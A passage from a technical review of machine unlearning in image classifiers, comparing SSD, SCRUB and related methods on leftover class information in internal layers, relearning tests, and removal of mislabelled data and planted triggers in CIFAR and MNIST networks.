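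*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) instead fine-tunes the unlearned network on a candidate class. A network previously trained on the class tends to learn it faster than one that never was, so fast learning can reveal that the class was deleted. The attacker must be able to train the network, whereas the other attacks need only its outputs.

### Strong attacks on SSD

In November 2026, Vahedifar and colleagues tested SSD, SCRUB and other methods with a per-image attack. For each test, they trained 16 shadow models, put each forgotten image in exactly eight of the training sets, and applied the same unlearning method to all 16 models. The attacker had to distinguish the unlearned network from a retrained one.

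Across all the methods, the simple attack detected less leakage than the per-image attack in 48 of 54 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 53 of 54 on CIFAR-100, with median gaps of 22.1 and 19.5 points. For whole classes, the median gaps were 38.3 and 30.1 points, so the simple attack understated leakage most on the task where unlearning looked most complete. However, when false alarms were limited to 1%, the attacker could seldom make a confident judgment about a single image.

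Forget accuracy did not reliably indicate these leaks. In one test on random CIFAR-100 images, a method called SalUn had a forget accuracy of 74.8%, close to the retrained model's 69.5%, but the attacker reached an AUC of 0.89. Vahedifar and colleagues' own method had a forget accuracy of 95.6%, much further from the retrained model's, but the attacker's AUC was only 0.55.

SSD did not fully remove the class in any of the test's six whole-class cases, so the attack partly measures a failure to forget. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues cite SSD but did not try their nearest-class attack on it. SSD might resist that attack better than SCRUB does, because it leaves many of the features that similar classes share. None of these strong attacks has been tried on a network from which well-tuned SSD has removed a whole class.

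## Whether the class is gone from the network's internal layers

Most of the attacks described so far use only a network's outputs. Anyone who has the weights can also inspect the layers before the output. Those layers may still separate the forgotten class from the others even when forget accuracy is 0%.

### How a network can stop naming a class it still separates

In a ResNet-18, the last layer receives 512 numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the image. It turns them into a score for each class $k$:

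$$z_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$$

Here $h$ is the list of features, $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$, and the bias $b_k$ is a constant.

Suppose a picture of an airplane scores 12 for "airplane" and 7 for "bird". Lowering the airplane bias by 20 cuts the first score to −8, so the network classifies the picture as "bird". If the "airplane" score never led the next-highest score by 20 or more on any image, the network will never predict "airplane" again, and forget accuracy will be 0%. But the network still computes the same features for every image, and restoring that one bias would make it classify airplanes as it did before.

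Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that changing only the forgotten class's bias in a five-layer convolutional network substantially lowered forget accuracy. Several of the unlearning methods they tested also made this bias strongly negative. Retraining produces a negative bias too, because training keeps lowering the score of a class that is never the correct answer, so the negative bias doesn't prove that those methods only hid the class.

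Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that different features can produce identical outputs. With 512 features and ten scores, there are at least 502 independent directions in which the features can move without changing any score. If a retrained network's features for every forgotten image were shifted along one of these directions, its outputs would stay the same, but a linear function of the features could detect the shift. *Forgetting by Rewriting* makes a similar argument by adding the original network's features to an altered network through connections of zero weight. These artificial constructions show that output tests can't rule out a hidden trace, but they don't show that SSD or SCRUB leaves one.

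### Linear probes and centred kernel alignment

A linear probe tests whether a network's features still distinguish the forgotten class from the others. The tester freezes the network and trains a new last layer on its features, using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. If the new layer can recognise that class, the features still distinguish it.

In this test, an unlearned network's score should match that of a network retrained without the class. A network that never saw a class can still partly separate it from others, because features learned from ships and birds also respond to airplanes. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, a new last layer on ResNet-18s retrained without cats recognised 65.8% of held-out cats, compared with 85.1% for the original networks. Only a score above the retrained network's suggests that unlearning left something behind, while a score well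 below it means that the method erased more than retraining would.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. Comparing their features one by one wouldn't work, because feature 17 in one network may match feature 300 in another, or a mixture of several. CKA instead compares how similar the images are to each other within each network. Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold one image's features in the first network, and let $Y$ hold the same for the second, after subtracting the average from each column. Then

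$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of two images' features, so the table shows which images the network treats as alike. The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator rescales the total so that identical patterns score 1. Rotating the features or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the score.

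CKA on the forgotten images alone compares how two networks arrange airplanes relative to other airplanes. It subtracts the average, which removes the position of airplanes as a group. The score therefore can't show whether airplanes are still separate from ships and birds, which a probe does test.

### SCRUB and SSD beside ten retrained networks

Yong and colleagues made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 forget the airplane class. They compared the result with ten networks retrained from different random seeds, and used another retrained network as a control. Retraining the ten networks took about an hour in total on one A100 graphics card. They ran SSD with α = 10 and λ = 1, and SCRUB with two max-steps and three min-steps. If SSD's code computes importance image by image, no weight can pass the α = 10 threshold on CIFAR-10. SSD forgot the class completely, so they probably used the version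 that computes importance in batches.

The accuracies below are for training images. All the feature measurements come from the 512 features just before the last layer.

| | Unaltered | Retrained control | SCRUB | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 98.65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retain accuracy | 98.35% | 98.74% | 98.98% | 97.39% |
| CKA with retrained networks, forgotten images | 0.580 | 0.800 | 0.517 | 0.603 |
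| CKA with retrained networks, retained images | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.819 | 0.897 |
| Direction of change, forgotten images (cosine) | – | 0.956 | 0.925 | 0.884 |
| Direction of change, retained images (cosine) | – | 0.543 | −0.280 | −0.336 |
| Linear probe, forgotten class | 98.2% | 45.1% | 46.0% | 70.2% |

Both methods succeed when judged by accuracy, but neither comes close to retraining when judged by CKA on the forgotten images. The original network scored 0.580, and SSD moved it only about a tenth of the way to 0.800. SCRUB's network scored 0.517, so by this measure it was less like a retrained network than the original was, even though the original still recognised airplanes. Both methods also made the network less like the retrained ones on the retained images.

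These gaps are larger than random variation in retraining would produce. Yong and colleagues resampled their ten retrained networks 10,000 times to estimate how much valid retrained networks differ. The normal range was 0.777 to 0.836 for forgotten images and 0.914 to 0.936 for retained ones. SCRUB and SSD fell outside both ranges in every resample, while the control almost always fell inside.

However, a low CKA score doesn't prove that knowledge of airplanes remains, because it shows only that the features differ from a retrained network's. UNSIR, the method that damages a class with noise, scored just 0.017 on the forgotten images because it had wrecked the network's features, and it had also reduced retain accuracy to 28%.

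The linear probe tests for remaining knowledge more directly. A new last layer trained on SCRUB's features recognised 46.0% of airplanes, almost the same as the 45.1% for retraining, while one trained on SSD's features recognised 70.2%. Yong and colleagues don't report how much the retrained score varies between runs, but the five networks retrained without cats in *Forgetting by Rewriting* differed by less than three points on a similar test. SSD's 25-point excess is therefore unlikely to be chance, but SCRUB's one-point difference could be.

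CKA and the probe can rank methods in opposite orders. POUR-P, which edits only the features before the last layer, had a higher CKA score on the forgotten images (0.627) than SSD or SCRUB, but the probe recovered 83.4% of airplanes from its features.

### Did the features move in the right direction?

The cosines in the table compare the directions in which unlearning and retraining moved the average features. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. On the forgotten images, both methods moved the average in nearly the same direction as retraining did. SCRUB moved it about 7% farther than retraining, and SSD about 31% farther.

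On the retained images, the direction of SCRUB's shift differed from that of retraining's by about 106 degrees, and SSD's differed by about 110 degrees. SCRUB's shift was also 4.6 times as large as retraining's, and SSD's was 2.6 times as large.

This difference between forgotten and retained images is weak evidence that the class remains, though Yong and colleagues treat it as a failure of unlearning. A network's owner has no particular reason to want the features of cats and ships to move when the network forgets airplanes. Part of the shift under retraining is also random, which is why the control's cosine with the other retrained networks was only 0.543. The drift matters mainly as a side effect on the rest of the network.

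Interpreting the cosines also depends on feature 17 having roughly the same function in every network. The CIFAR-10 networks all started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably kept their features aligned. The CIFAR-100 networks had no such pretraining, so their cosines are harder to interpret.

Yong and colleagues also argue that the remaining mismatch is concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves the forgotten images, but the evidence for these two methods is mixed. Along that direction, SSD's network was less similar to retrained networks than their normal variation would explain, but its similarity was close to the median for 100 random directions. SCRUB showed only a moderate mismatch compared with retrained networks, and the mismatch was not specific to that direction when compared with random ones.

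All these results concern the last set of features. In the three earlier stages that Yong and colleagues measured, even the unaltered network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one, so CKA can show little there about whether a method removed the class. The unlearned networks looked closer to retrained ones under SVCCA, an older similarity measure, than under CKA, so the size of the gap depends partly on the measure.

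### What five airplane pictures bring back

In a relearning test, Yong and colleagues trained each network briefly on five of the forgotten airplane pictures. They counted how many epochs each network needed to recognise at least 90% of held-out airplanes, then measured its accuracy on held-out images of the other classes.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retain accuracy at that point |
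|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |

SCRUB's fast recovery is misleading. Its results are close to those of a network that labels every picture "airplane", which gets every airplane right and everything else wrong. The test shows that training on airplanes alone easily breaks SCRUB's network, but not that the network can still tell airplanes from other things.

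SSD's result is better evidence that a trace of the class remains. Its networks relearned the class sooner than any retrained network while still classifying most other images correctly. Their retain accuracy was higher partly because they trained for less time, since every extra epoch on airplanes alone can damage the other classes. There were also only three SSD runs. But the faster recovery agrees with the probe, and the SSD networks exceeded the retrained networks on both measures.

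The comparison with retrained networks is essential because most of them also regained the class from five pictures. They had already learned from CIFAR-100 and then from ships and trucks. Without the comparison, any network with good general features would appear to have kept the forgotten class.

Even if a network recovers the class beyond what a network retrained without it can, that doesn't prove that someone can extract private data. This test restored the general ability to label airplanes. It didn't reconstruct a training picture or identify which pictures the network had trained on, and it required access to the weights and a few labelled images. For a class such as airplanes, easier relearning matters if the owner wanted to disable the ability permanently. If the class is one person's face, recovering the ability to recognize it could harm privacy, but the test would still have to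 compare that recovery with that of a network never trained on the person's face.

### Larger datasets and other networks

Yong and colleagues repeated their comparisons on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer, ViT-Tiny. They conclude that the same mismatch appears in all these settings. But in most of them, at least one method had already failed on ordinary accuracy, so its failure wasn't hidden in the internal layers.

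| Dataset and network | Original retain accuracy | SCRUB: forget / retain | SSD: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 96.9% | 0.4% / 99.2% | 0% / 64.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 92.0% | 67.8% / 98.3% | 0% / 68.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 74.6% | 26.5% / 79.1% | 0% / 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 99.95% | 0% / 99.9% | 0% / 80.5% |

SSD forgot the class in all four settings but lost between 19 and 52 points of retain accuracy. At least on CIFAR-100, an unsuitable α probably explains part of the loss. Yong and colleagues used α = 10 for both ResNets there, whereas Muizz and colleagues found that α = 50 worked best for their ResNet-18, with almost no loss of accuracy.

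SCRUB forgot the class in only two of the four settings. On ResNet-50, it moved the average features away from the direction in which retraining moved them, even for images of the class it was meant to forget. This might be expected, since the network still recognised two-thirds of those images.

These comparisons also used one retrained network as the reference instead of ten, so they don't show how much of each gap is random. The best evidence in this group that a network can have good accuracy but unusual features is SCRUB on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny. SSD left most of the other classes intact only in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

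### Refitting the last layer

*Forgetting by Rewriting* also tests the internal layers after applying both methods to small convolutional networks. The networks had to forget the digit 3 in MNIST or class 3 in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The first test refits the last layer using images of every class. The second learns a linear map from the altered network's features to the original network's, then applies the original last layer. The second test requires a copy of the original network, so it is a research tool rather than a realistic attack.

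| Accuracy on the forgotten class | Original | Range of five retrained networks | SCRUB | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, after unlearning | 98.8% | 0% | 32.4% | 36.7% |
| MNIST, last layer refitted | 97.5% | 94–96% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, features mapped to original | 97.1% | 47–71% | 92.0% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, after unlearning | 87.2% | 0% | 25.9% | 9.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, last layer refitted | 93.6% | 90–93% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
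| Fashion-MNIST, features mapped to original | 87.7% | 27–56% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

The refitting test can barely distinguish the methods, because retrained networks already separate an unseen digit so well that a score of 97% is only slightly above theirs. The mapping test can distinguish them much better, and on it both methods scored far above the retrained networks.

Neither method reached 0% forget accuracy, and each had only one round of tuning, so these scores can't establish what would remain in the internal layers after a successful run. On MNIST, SSD cut accuracy on the forgotten digit from 98.8% to 36.7%, but both internal scores stayed within 0.1 points of the original model's. SSD seems to have changed how the network used its features while leaving the features themselves almost unchanged.

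### Relearning a class without any images

A person trying to restore a class may have none of its pictures. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, test whether the altered network alone is enough. They applied their test to ten unlearning methods, including SCRUB but not SSD. It works as follows:

1. Generate random lists of features and let the network's last layer assign each one to a class.
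2. For each retained class, keep the lists that the layer classifies most confidently, with the labels it gave them.
3. Take the least confident lists, which lie near the boundaries between classes, and label them as the forgotten class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on both groups, then test it on real images.

The boundary lists only have to push the last layer in a direction that also raises the airplane score for real airplanes, so they need not resemble real airplanes themselves. Dehghani and colleagues show that one training step raises this score on average if the mean of the random lists points in a direction close enough to that of the mean of the real airplane features.

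They combine the results into a relearning score:

$$\text{RS}=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}$$

$R_f$ is the gain in forget accuracy, and $R_r$ is 1 minus any loss in retain accuracy, both as fractions. If forget accuracy rises from 0% to 47% while retain accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, the score is about 0.63. Labelling every image as the forgotten class would score poorly because $R_r$ would be very low.

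The comparison is an existing attack that averages the features of five real images of the forgotten class and uses the average to rebuild that class's weights in the last layer. The table gives accuracy on held-out images of the forgotten class after each test, averaged over ten ResNet-18 forgetting tasks per dataset.

| Dataset | Random features: retrained | Random features: SCRUB | Five real images: retrained | Five real images: SCRUB |
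|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 33.2% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.7% | 75.0% | 39.6% | 47.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.4% | 35.8% | 4.2% | 59.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was no easier to restore in SCRUB's network than in a retrained one, which agrees with the result of Yong and colleagues' probe. Dehghani and colleagues report an excess relearning score of 0.12 for SCRUB in the random-feature test, but this is the largest excess among the ten classes, and the largest of ten differences would usually be positive even if two methods were equal on average.

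On CIFAR-100, both tests recovered more from SCRUB's network than from the retrained one. SCRUB had also reduced retain accuracy there from 80.0% to 71.1%, so its settings were probably poor. When SCRUB removed five or ten CIFAR-100 classes at once, retain accuracy stayed at about 80%, and the random-feature test recovered nothing from either network. With five real images per class, accuracy on the forgotten classes was 13.2% for SCRUB and 8.2% for retraining when five classes were removed, and 11.3% and 10.6% when ten were. Dehghani and colleagues warn that their test is less reliable for several classes at once, because matching boundary lists to classes then involves guesswork.

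On Tiny ImageNet, the two relearning tests gave different results for SCRUB. Its average was slightly below retraining's with random features but 55 points above it with five real images, so a network can pass one relearning test and fail another.

### Why SSD and SCRUB could leave different traces

The two methods' mechanisms suggest an explanation for these patterns, although none of the experiments tests it directly.

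The last layer's weights for the forgotten class are obvious candidates for SSD to shrink. For a weight connecting feature $j$ to the airplane score, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=(q-y)\,h_j$$

where $q$ is the predicted probability of "airplane" and $y$ is 1 for airplanes and 0 otherwise. Suppose $q$ is 0.99 for airplanes and 0.0005 for everything else, and the feature is equally strong for all images. The squared gradient is then 400 times larger for airplanes. On CIFAR-10, the weight's importance ratio would be about 9.8, almost at the ceiling of 10.

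SSD would therefore tend to select such weights early as the threshold falls, while sparing features that airplanes share with birds. A new last layer can use these features to recognise airplanes again. This would explain the 70.2% probe score and the nearly unchanged features on MNIST. It also fits Cho and colleagues' finding that SSD mostly selects weights in later layers.

SCRUB's max-steps can change every layer, so they could make airplane features less distinct, which would fit the low probe score on CIFAR-10. But its objective doesn't push those features to be arranged as they are in a retrained network, which would fit the low CKA score.

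The min-steps protect the network's outputs on the retained images but not the features that produce them. Those features can move far along the 502 directions that don't affect any score while retain accuracy stays at 99%. That may be why SCRUB moved the retained images' average features 4.6 times as far as retraining did.

### Removing the class at several depths

Hatami and colleagues argue that an unlearning method should remove what separates the forgotten class throughout the network without damaging what separates the others. They measure this with a selectivity score for each layer:

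$$\text{selectivity}=(A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}})-(R_{\text{before}}-R_{\text{after}})$$

$A$ measures how well a linear probe separates forgotten images from retained ones, and $R$ is a probe's accuracy in telling the retained classes apart. Selectivity is the drop in $A$ minus the drop in $R$. If $A$ falls by 5 points and $R$ by 7, selectivity is −2, so the method damaged the retained classes more than it erased the forgotten one.

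Seven earlier methods, including SSD but not SCRUB, were tested on a five-layer network that had to forget cats and dogs. Their selectivity was described as weak, near zero or negative. SSD's accuracies on ResNet-18 show a clear lack of selectivity. It reduced forget accuracy to 0% on every dataset, but retain accuracy fell from 84.8% to 65.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.7% to 31.9% on CIFAR-100. On a Vision Transformer, retain accuracy changed by only +1.5 and −2.2 points, respectively.

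These SSD results call for some caution because one accuracy gain seems surprisingly large. On the five-layer network, SSD supposedly raised CIFAR-10 retain accuracy from 89.6% to 94.1% without any training. Blocking the forgotten class's output, which removes every mistaken use of that label, raised it only to 90.9%.

Hatami and colleagues also made the five-layer network forget nine CIFAR-10 classes one after another, which Foster and colleagues had not tested. SSD removed the first class completely but left 42.3% accuracy on the second and 98.2% on the seventh. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 86.4% after the first request to 70.9% after the seventh. SSD increasingly failed to remove new classes and kept damaging the retained ones, though accuracy on the classes it had already removed did not recover much.

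Their alternative, depth-aware modulation by projection (DAMP), edits the network once, without further training. At each of five stages, it averages the features of every class. It then subtracts from the forgotten class's average whatever a combination of the retained classes' averages can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is a direction $u$ specific to the forgotten class. DAMP makes the next layer less sensitive to that direction:

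$$W' = W(I-s\,uu^\top)$$

$W$ holds the next layer's weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. At $s=1$, the direction has no effect on the next layer. DAMP uses a larger $s$ in deeper stages and where a probe separates the forgotten class more easily.

On ResNet-18, DAMP reduced forget accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class to 0%, with retain accuracy at 86.2%, close to the retrained model's 86.0%. It was less successful at removing 5% of Tiny ImageNet's classes from the five-layer network, where retain accuracy fell from 54.8% to 34.7%.

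Projection can also remove too much. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, a simplified version of DAMP left only 1.3% accuracy on the digit 3 in the mapping test, far below the 47–71% for retrained networks. When only a single layer was edited, the forgotten digit could still be detectable in the next one. After one such edit, a linear probe explained only about 1% of the variation between the forgotten digit and the others at the edited layer, but 46% one layer later.

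## Removing the effects of wrong labels and planted triggers

In ordinary class forgetting, the forget set contains correctly labelled images that the network should stop recognising. When the images have wrong labels or planted triggers, the network should instead start classifying them correctly. The network's owner may also have found only some of these images. SSD and SCRUB fail in different ways under these conditions.

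Most of the experiments use one of two kinds of corruption:

- **A planted trigger** is a small pattern, such as a few white pixels in a corner, that makes the network output a class of an attacker's choice. The attacker adds the pattern to some training images and changes their labels to that class. The trained network then handles normal pictures well but assigns the chosen class to almost anything with the pattern.
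- **Interclass confusion** occurs when some images in each of two classes carry the other class's label, so the network mixes up the two.

### SCRUB with every wrong label known

In 2023, Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB on interclass confusion. They used five CIFAR-10 classes with 100 training images each, and swapped labels between 50 images from one class and 50 from another. All 100 mislabelled images went into the forget set, so every label in the retain set was correct. The table shows averages over three runs for the 200 held-out images of the two confused classes.

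| | ResNet: one class mistaken for the other | ResNet: all mistakes | All-CNN: one class mistaken for the other | All-CNN: all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0 images | 56.0% | 80.7 images | 49.0% |
| Retrained | 18.3 | 24.0% | 11.3 | 19.0% |
| SCRUB | 19.7 | 19.0% | 18.0 | 26.0% |
| Bad-T | 27.0 | 47.3% | 25.7 | 39.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.3 | 52.0% | 67.3 | 43.7% |

The confusion figures must be counts rather than percentages, because 92% of the images can't be confused if only 56% are misclassified. Guessing between the two labels would produce about 100 confusions, so the original ResNet had learned almost nothing about telling the two classes apart.

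SCRUB removed most of the confusions and nearly matched retraining on the ResNet. On All-CNN it left about 7 more confused images than retraining, but its standard deviation was 11 images, so the gap could be chance. Bad-T also reduced the confusions, but mostly by replacing them with other mistakes. This fits its design, since copying a random network's outputs doesn't lead the student to the right label.

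### When the owner has found only some of the bad images

Finding every bad image in a large dataset is unrealistic. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested SSD, SCRUB and other methods with 10% to 100% of the bad images identified. The forget set contained only the identified images, and the other bad images stayed in the retain set with their wrong labels.

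The experiments used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a much larger network, WideResNet-28x10, on CIFAR-100. The trigger was a patch of white pixels at the bottom right covering 0.3% of the image, or about three pixels in a 32 by 32 image. It was added to 500 training images, 1% of the data, and those images were relabelled as class zero. For interclass confusion, labels were swapped between half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and between half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100.

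Goel and colleagues measured two accuracies on held-out images. Corrected accuracy is the share of correct answers on images with the trigger, or on images of the two confused classes. Retain accuracy is the same share on all the other images.

SSD restored corrected accuracy on images with the trigger even when only 10% of the poisoned images were known. SCRUB and retraining did poorly until most of them were known, and retraining showed no improvement with less than 80% identified. On interclass confusion, by contrast, SSD never improved on the original network, even with every mislabelled image identified, while SCRUB improved gradually as the identified share grew.

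SSD removed the trigger's effect but damaged the rest of the network in doing so. The table gives the change in accuracy on the retained data, in percentage points, averaged over the different shares of manipulated data that were identified.

| Corruption | Original accuracy | SSD | SCRUB | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | −8.9 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Trigger, CIFAR-100 | 73.8% | −3.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
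| Confusion, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | −1.6 | −3.3 | +0.4 |
| Confusion, CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | −5.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The way Goel and colleagues chose settings may have contributed to SSD's losses. They tried 50 combinations for SSD and eight for SCRUB, and scored each by averaging validation accuracy with the share of identified images whose predicted class had changed. This rule has the advantage of not needing the correct labels. But a setting that lowered accuracy by nine points would still score higher if it changed the predicted class of just over another 9% of the identified images.

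SSD was also the fastest method, at 1.8 minutes per run compared with 16.9 for SCRUB and 49.9 for retraining.

### Why SCRUB can bring a trigger back

Suppose the owner has found 50 of the 500 poisoned images. The other 450 are still in the retain set, labelled as class zero, and the teacher has also learned the trigger, so both terms of SCRUB's min-steps train the student to put them in class zero. Because all 450 share one pattern, the student can relearn the rule that this pattern means class zero and apply it to the 50 identified images and to new images with the pattern.

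Goel and colleagues' schedule leaves plenty of time for this. The student model makes 1,000 updates and moves away from the teacher only during the first 200, so the last 800 are all on contaminated data.

Retraining uses no teacher and fails in the same way, which shows that the leftover images are enough to plant the trigger again. No experiment separates the effect of these images from the teacher's.

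The leftover labels may also explain why partial identification helps more with confusion than with triggers. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of cats and dogs, and the swap gave 5,000 of them wrong labels. If the owner finds and removes half of the wrongly labelled images, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by two to one, and removing more improves the ratio further. But every remaining image with the trigger pattern is labelled as class zero, whether 450 poisoned images remain or 100, so there are no correctly labelled examples to counter the link between the pattern and that class.

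SCRUB did much better on PCam, a set of lymph node scans whose two labels indicate whether the tissue contains cancer that has spread. It removed much of the trigger's effect even when only a small share of the poisoned images had been identified. Goel and colleagues had expected this because, with two labels, moving the student away from the wrong one moves it toward the right one. The result also complicates the explanation based on leftover images, since the PCam retain set contained undiscovered poisoned images too and the min-steps evidently don't always restore the trigger.

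### Why SSD removes a trigger but not a confusion

SSD never trains on the leftover images. They do affect $F_{\text{all}}$, the importance of each weight to the whole training set, but only slightly. Suppose a weight has importance $g$ for every image with the trigger and zero for all others. With 500 such images among 50,000,

$$F_{\text{forget}} = g,\qquad F_{\text{all}} = \frac{500}{50{,}000}\,g = 0.01\,g,\qquad \frac{F_{\text{forget}}}{F_{\text{all}}} = 100$$

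The ratio is 100 whether the owner has identified 50 of the images or all 500, because a sample of similar images has about the same average as the full group. SSD therefore needs only a representative sample of the poisoned images.

SSD can remove a planted trigger only if some weights respond mainly to that trigger. This is a version of SSD's general assumption that the unwanted knowledge is stored in few weights. Goel and colleagues support it by comparing importance ratios. A few weights had ratios as high as about 800 with the trigger, while the highest ratio with interclass confusion was below 200. They conclude that the trigger depends on a few weights and the confusion on many.

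The size of the forget set also affects these ratios, so the comparison is only suggestive. If both sets of ratios came from CIFAR-10, the confusion involved ten times as many images as the trigger. By the formula above, a weight that mattered only to the mislabelled images would have a ratio of 10, however concentrated the confusion was, while one that mattered only to the images with the trigger would have a ratio of 100. But set size can't explain SSD's failure on CIFAR-100, where both kinds of corruption affected 1% of the data.

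A more basic obstacle is that SSD can only weaken what the network has already learned. An image of a truck with a trigger still looks like a truck, and the network already recognises trucks, so it can classify the image correctly once the trigger's effect is gone. But when half of all cats are labelled "dog" and half of all dogs "cat", the labels contain no general information about which animal is which. The network may have memorised individual images, but it hasn't learned a general difference that SSD could uncover. SCRUB's min-steps can teach the network this difference from the correctly labelled images.

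This is an inference from the set-up, and it can't be the whole explanation, because SSD also failed to help on CIFAR-10 when only a quarter of the cats and dogs were mislabelled and most labels were still informative. Another likely reason is that the network needs the weights behind the confusion, such as those that respond to fur or ears, to recognise both animals. Shrinking those weights would not make cats and dogs easier to tell apart.

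### Adapting SSD to triggers

SSD's inventors, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, responded with a version for poisoned data in *Potion* (2024). They argue that SSD damages the network because it sometimes underestimates a weight's importance to the whole dataset. This importance is the denominator of the ratio, so a value wrongly close to zero makes an ordinary weight look highly specialised.

Potion starts from the loss-free version of SSD and changes one detail of the importance score. The loss-free version uses the gradient of the squared length of the network's output, and Potion uses the gradient of the length itself:

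$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k)\rVert}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

The gradient of $\lVert f\rVert^2$ is $2\lVert f\rVert$ times the gradient of $\lVert f\rVert$, so the loss-free score gives more influence to images with large outputs. Potion removes this factor. Schoepf and colleagues use simulated outputs to show that removing it produces fewer extreme importance values.

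Potion also selects its settings automatically. It changes more and more weights until the network stops giving the attacker's label to the identified images, then adds a margin because those images are only a sample of the poisoned ones. The search doesn't require the total number of poisoned images.

Schoepf and colleagues repeated the trigger tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the data poisoned. The number of poisoned images identified ranged from one to all of them.

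| | Poison corrected | Average loss of accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |
| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Retraining | 40.7% | – |

SSD occasionally lowers accuracy by up to 20 points, far more than its average suggests, even though Goel and colleagues tuned it extensively. Potion therefore avoids much of the accuracy loss that SSD causes, at least in tests by its inventors on the kind of corruption they designed it for.

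### How similar the bad images are to one another

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), who include inventors of both SSD and SCRUB, tested Potion and SCRUB on a wider range of corruption. They sort tasks by the share of the bad images that the owner has found and by regularity, which is how much those images have in common. Regularity is low for random wrong labels, intermediate for interclass confusion and high for triggers.

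A network that trains on an undiscovered image with a random wrong label may memorise that label, but the mistake stays mostly with that image. If a few undiscovered images contain a trigger, the network can learn a rule that applies to every image with the same pattern. This is why SCRUB and retraining do especially badly when the corruption is regular, as it is with a trigger, and partly undiscovered.

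Potion has the opposite weakness. Schoepf and colleagues found that it removes triggers well but ruins the network on less regular tasks. Images with random wrong labels, for example, share no pattern, so the network is unlikely to have stored them all in the same few weights.

The table averages results over all three kinds of corruption and ten identified shares, from 10% to 100%. Each test corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a ResNet-9 with half its usual capacity.

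| | Corrupted images classified correctly | Clean test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Reversed training on the identified images | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Schoepf and colleagues propose REM, a method that adds spare capacity to the network, weakens what the original part learned from the identified images, and then trains on the full dataset. During this training, all the identified images pass through the same path in the added part. The bad associations, including those from harmful images that nobody identified, tend to collect there, and the owner deletes the added part at the end.

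These results are only indirect evidence about SSD, since the comparison used Potion instead. They also average over very different tasks, so a user who knows the problem is a trigger would have little reason to reject Potion for handling random wrong labels badly.

### Both methods against four triggers

*Forgetting by Rewriting* also tests both methods on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The triggers were a white square, a faint noise image laid over the picture, a slight warping and a pattern of stripes. Each was applied to 1% of the training images, which were relabelled as class zero. The table gives the attack success rate, which is how often the trigger still produced the attacker's class, averaged over three networks.

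| | Original | Retrained | SCRUB | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square, all poison known | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| MNIST, square, half known | 100% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 30.5% |
| MNIST, square, 10% known | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 34.9% |
| MNIST, noise, 10% known | 98% | 95.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, square, all known | 93% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 43.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, square, half known | 93% | 83.7% | 93.4% | 43.1% |
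| Fashion-MNIST, square, 10% known | 93% | 92.0% | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise, 10% known | 77% | 70.0% | 88.2% | 24.1% |
| MNIST, accuracy on clean images | – | 98.2% | 98.7% | 41.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on clean images | – | 86.5% | 88.3% | 74.2% |

When all the poisoned images were known, SCRUB nearly eliminated the attack and kept its accuracy on clean images. When only half were known, it failed to remove the attack. For the noise trigger on Fashion-MNIST, it made the attack stronger than before, possibly because its min-steps trained the network further on the remaining poisoned images.

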